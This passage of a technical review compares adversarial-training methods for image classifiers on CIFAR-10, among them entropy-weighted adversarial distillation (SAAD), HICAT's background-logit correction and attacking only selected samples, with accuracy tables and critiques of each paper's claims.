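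Their measurements also suggest that robustness can improve substantially while vulnerability stays uneven across inputs, though making it more even may also help. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised accuracy under PGD from 51.78% to 57.68%, but the standard deviation of the increase in loss hardly changed, from 0.467 to 0.443. A penalty on the most vulnerable tenth of inputs cut that standard deviation to 0.196 but gave an accuracy of only 55.95%.

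### Changing what the network learns to match

In adversarial distillation, the measure can involve both the student and the teacher. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, observed that better teachers often produce worse students. They used a common distillation method to train a ResNet-18 on the outputs of the leading RobustBench network, which has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The student reached only 44.07%, while a teacher with 56.94% produced a student with 52.21%.

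Attacks aimed at the student transferred to the weaker teacher 98% of the time and to the stronger teacher 20% of the time. An attack counts as transferred if it moves the teacher's output closer to the one produced by an attack on the teacher itself than to its natural output. A teacher that the attack doesn't disturb gives nearly all the probability to one class, so the student gets an almost hard label and overfits to it.

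Lee and Chung's method, SAAD, weights each image's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image:

$$w_i = -\sum_k p^{T}_k(x_i')\,\log p^{T}_k(x_i')$$

With ten classes, the weight is about 0.08 if the teacher gives one class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest evenly among the others. The weight rises to about 1.8 if the teacher gives that class 0.5. Training therefore gives more weight to images that disturb both networks and very little to those on which the teacher's prediction stays confident.

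Lee and Chung use a bound to motivate entropy as a substitute for transfer. If $m$ is the smallest class probability in the teacher's output under its own attack, their transfer score is at least $w_i + \log m$, and a score of zero or more means that the attack transfers. They concede that the bound is uninformative when the teacher is very confident. But the entropy $w_i$ is at most $\log K$ and $m$ is at most $1/K$, so the bound can never exceed zero. It establishes transfer only in the trivial case where both outputs are uniform, so support for using entropy has to come from experiments.

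Those look impressive when the teacher transfers poorly. Compared with IGDM, the distillation method that SAAD builds on, the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are:

| Teacher | Natural, IGDM | AutoAttack, IGDM | Natural, SAAD | AutoAttack, SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading RobustBench network | 84.75% | 44.94% | 84.27% | 50.34% |
| A second teacher with poor transfer | 85.67% | 44.76% | 83.69% | 50.35% |
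| A teacher with good transfer | 85.31% | 52.55% | 85.78% | 52.69% |

Part of SAAD's gain may come from reducing robust overfitting, which early stopping also does. In the same experiments, ordinary adversarial training scored 40.85% under AutoAttack, about seven points below the usual figure for its best epoch, so the comparison probably uses the last epoch. With the leading teacher, the common distillation method lost 5.44 points under PGD-20 between its best epoch and its last, about as much as SAAD gains under AutoAttack. SAAD also averages the network's parameters over the later epochs, another known remedy for overfitting, and it is unclear whether the IGDM runs use averaging too. A confident teacher also gives small weights, which shrinks the whole loss, as in VIR.

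The weighting favours soft targets, and their softness may be what helps. When Lee and Chung mixed more of the true label into a good teacher's outputs, the student's predictions varied more between training sets and overfitting increased. This fits the success of label smoothing for hard images, although here the images with the softest targets also disturb the teacher's outputs.

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HICAT, a method that corrects the training target. HICAT uses inverse adversarial examples, which are images changed within the budget to *lower* the loss. The network's confident output on such an image serves as a target for its output on the attacked one. Because that confidence often comes from the background, HICAT subtracts part of the logits that the background produces alone. A score for each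 image determines how much is subtracted.

The score comes from a separate classifier, which sees the image once as it is and once with noise in place of the object:

$$b(x) = \frac{p_y(x) - p_y(x_B)}{|p_y(x) - p_y(x_B)| + \xi}$$

Here $x_B$ is the version without the object and $\xi$ is a small constant. (The paper writes the positive and negative differences as separate terms, which gives the same result.) A small network learns to predict $b$, and HICAT subtracts the background logits with a weight of $(1-b)/2$. Neither $b$ nor this weight measures vulnerability to attack.

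The score is also crude. Its numerator and denominator have almost the same magnitude, so $b$ is close to 1 or −1 unless the two probabilities are nearly equal. It is positive whenever the object increases confidence, which should be true of most images whether or not the background helps. Intermediate values come mainly from the small network's uncertainty about the sign.

Even so, the ablation is a useful test of individual adjustment. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.99% with the same weights for all images, 53.73% with weights averaged by class, and 54.56% with a separate weight for each image, a gain of 0.83 points over the class averages. The full method's natural accuracy was 85.92%. On WideResNet-34-10 without data augmentation, it reached 56.20% under AutoAttack, compared with 54.48% for its predecessor, DHAT, which always subtracts the background in full.

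### Attacking only some of the inputs

A vulnerability measure can also save computation. A ten-step attack needs ten forward and backward passes per image, plus one for the parameter update, so attacking only half of each batch would lower the average from eleven passes per image to six.

The experiment behind MART suggests attacking the misclassified images first, since leaving those unattacked reduced robustness by far the most. Easy images that are not attacked still stay in the training set, and removing them altogether lowered robustness in Lee and colleagues' experiments. A selection rule also has to identify reliably which images are safe to leave unattacked, and *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* uses a stability test for this.

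Lee and Chung used a much stricter selection in distillation. They trained on all 50,000 images for 90 of 200 epochs, then continued with only the 4,839 images whose attacks transferred to the teacher. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.00%, compared with 44.42% when training continued with the full set and 43.05% when it continued with the other 45,161 images. The selection roughly halved the number of images processed over the whole run, but natural accuracy fell from 84.28% to 80.70%.

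Overfitting may help explain the near-tie. The full run overfitted badly, and using a tenth of the images means a tenth of the updates per epoch, which gives the network less opportunity to overfit. Training on a random subset of 4,839 images would show how much the choice of images matters.

### Direction, measure or regularisation

The four methods with results for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 treat vulnerable images in different ways. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to ordinary adversarial training in the same paper:

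| Method | Treatment of vulnerable images | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-based budgets | Weaker attack than on safe images | +0.6 | +2.2 |
| MMA | Only as much attack as changes the prediction | +2.2 | −8.8 |
| SOVR | Another loss, gentler at first | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| ISEAT | Stronger smoothing | +0.1 | +3.1 |

Whether a method goes easier or harder on vulnerable images doesn't reliably predict how well it works. Margin-based budgets and MMA both go easier on them, with opposite results, while ISEAT goes harder and does best. The exact measure of vulnerability doesn't seem to matter much either. Fakorede and colleagues got nearly the same robustness from two measures that disagree about confidently misclassified images, and ISEAT did about as well with a simple cut-off at the top 10% as with a full ranking.

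Added regularisation explains more of the gains than scoring images individually. Smoothing all images equally accounts for about nine-tenths of ISEAT's gain, and OVR still helps when applied to every image. HICAT is the main exception in this group, since its individual scores account for over 1.5 points, but those scores concern backgrounds. Difficulty-proportional label smoothing is another exception, because smoothing all images equally achieved almost nothing. It measures difficulty as an average over 90 epochs of training, whereas budgets, SOVR and ISEAT all use the network's current output.

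The successful methods in the table also keep a substantial adversarial loss on every image. MMA attacks images near the boundary very weakly, and GAIRAT gives almost no weight to images far from it. Both lose much of their robustness under AutoAttack. SAAD gives some images very little weight and still improves robustness, but only with teachers whose confident outputs would otherwise cause severe overfitting.

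Reversing ISEAT's ranking, so that the least vulnerable images get the strongest smoothing, would test whether the direction of the ranking matters while keeping the vulnerability measure and the total penalty the same. If accuracy under AutoAttack stayed near 56%, the ranking would help only by weakening the penalty.
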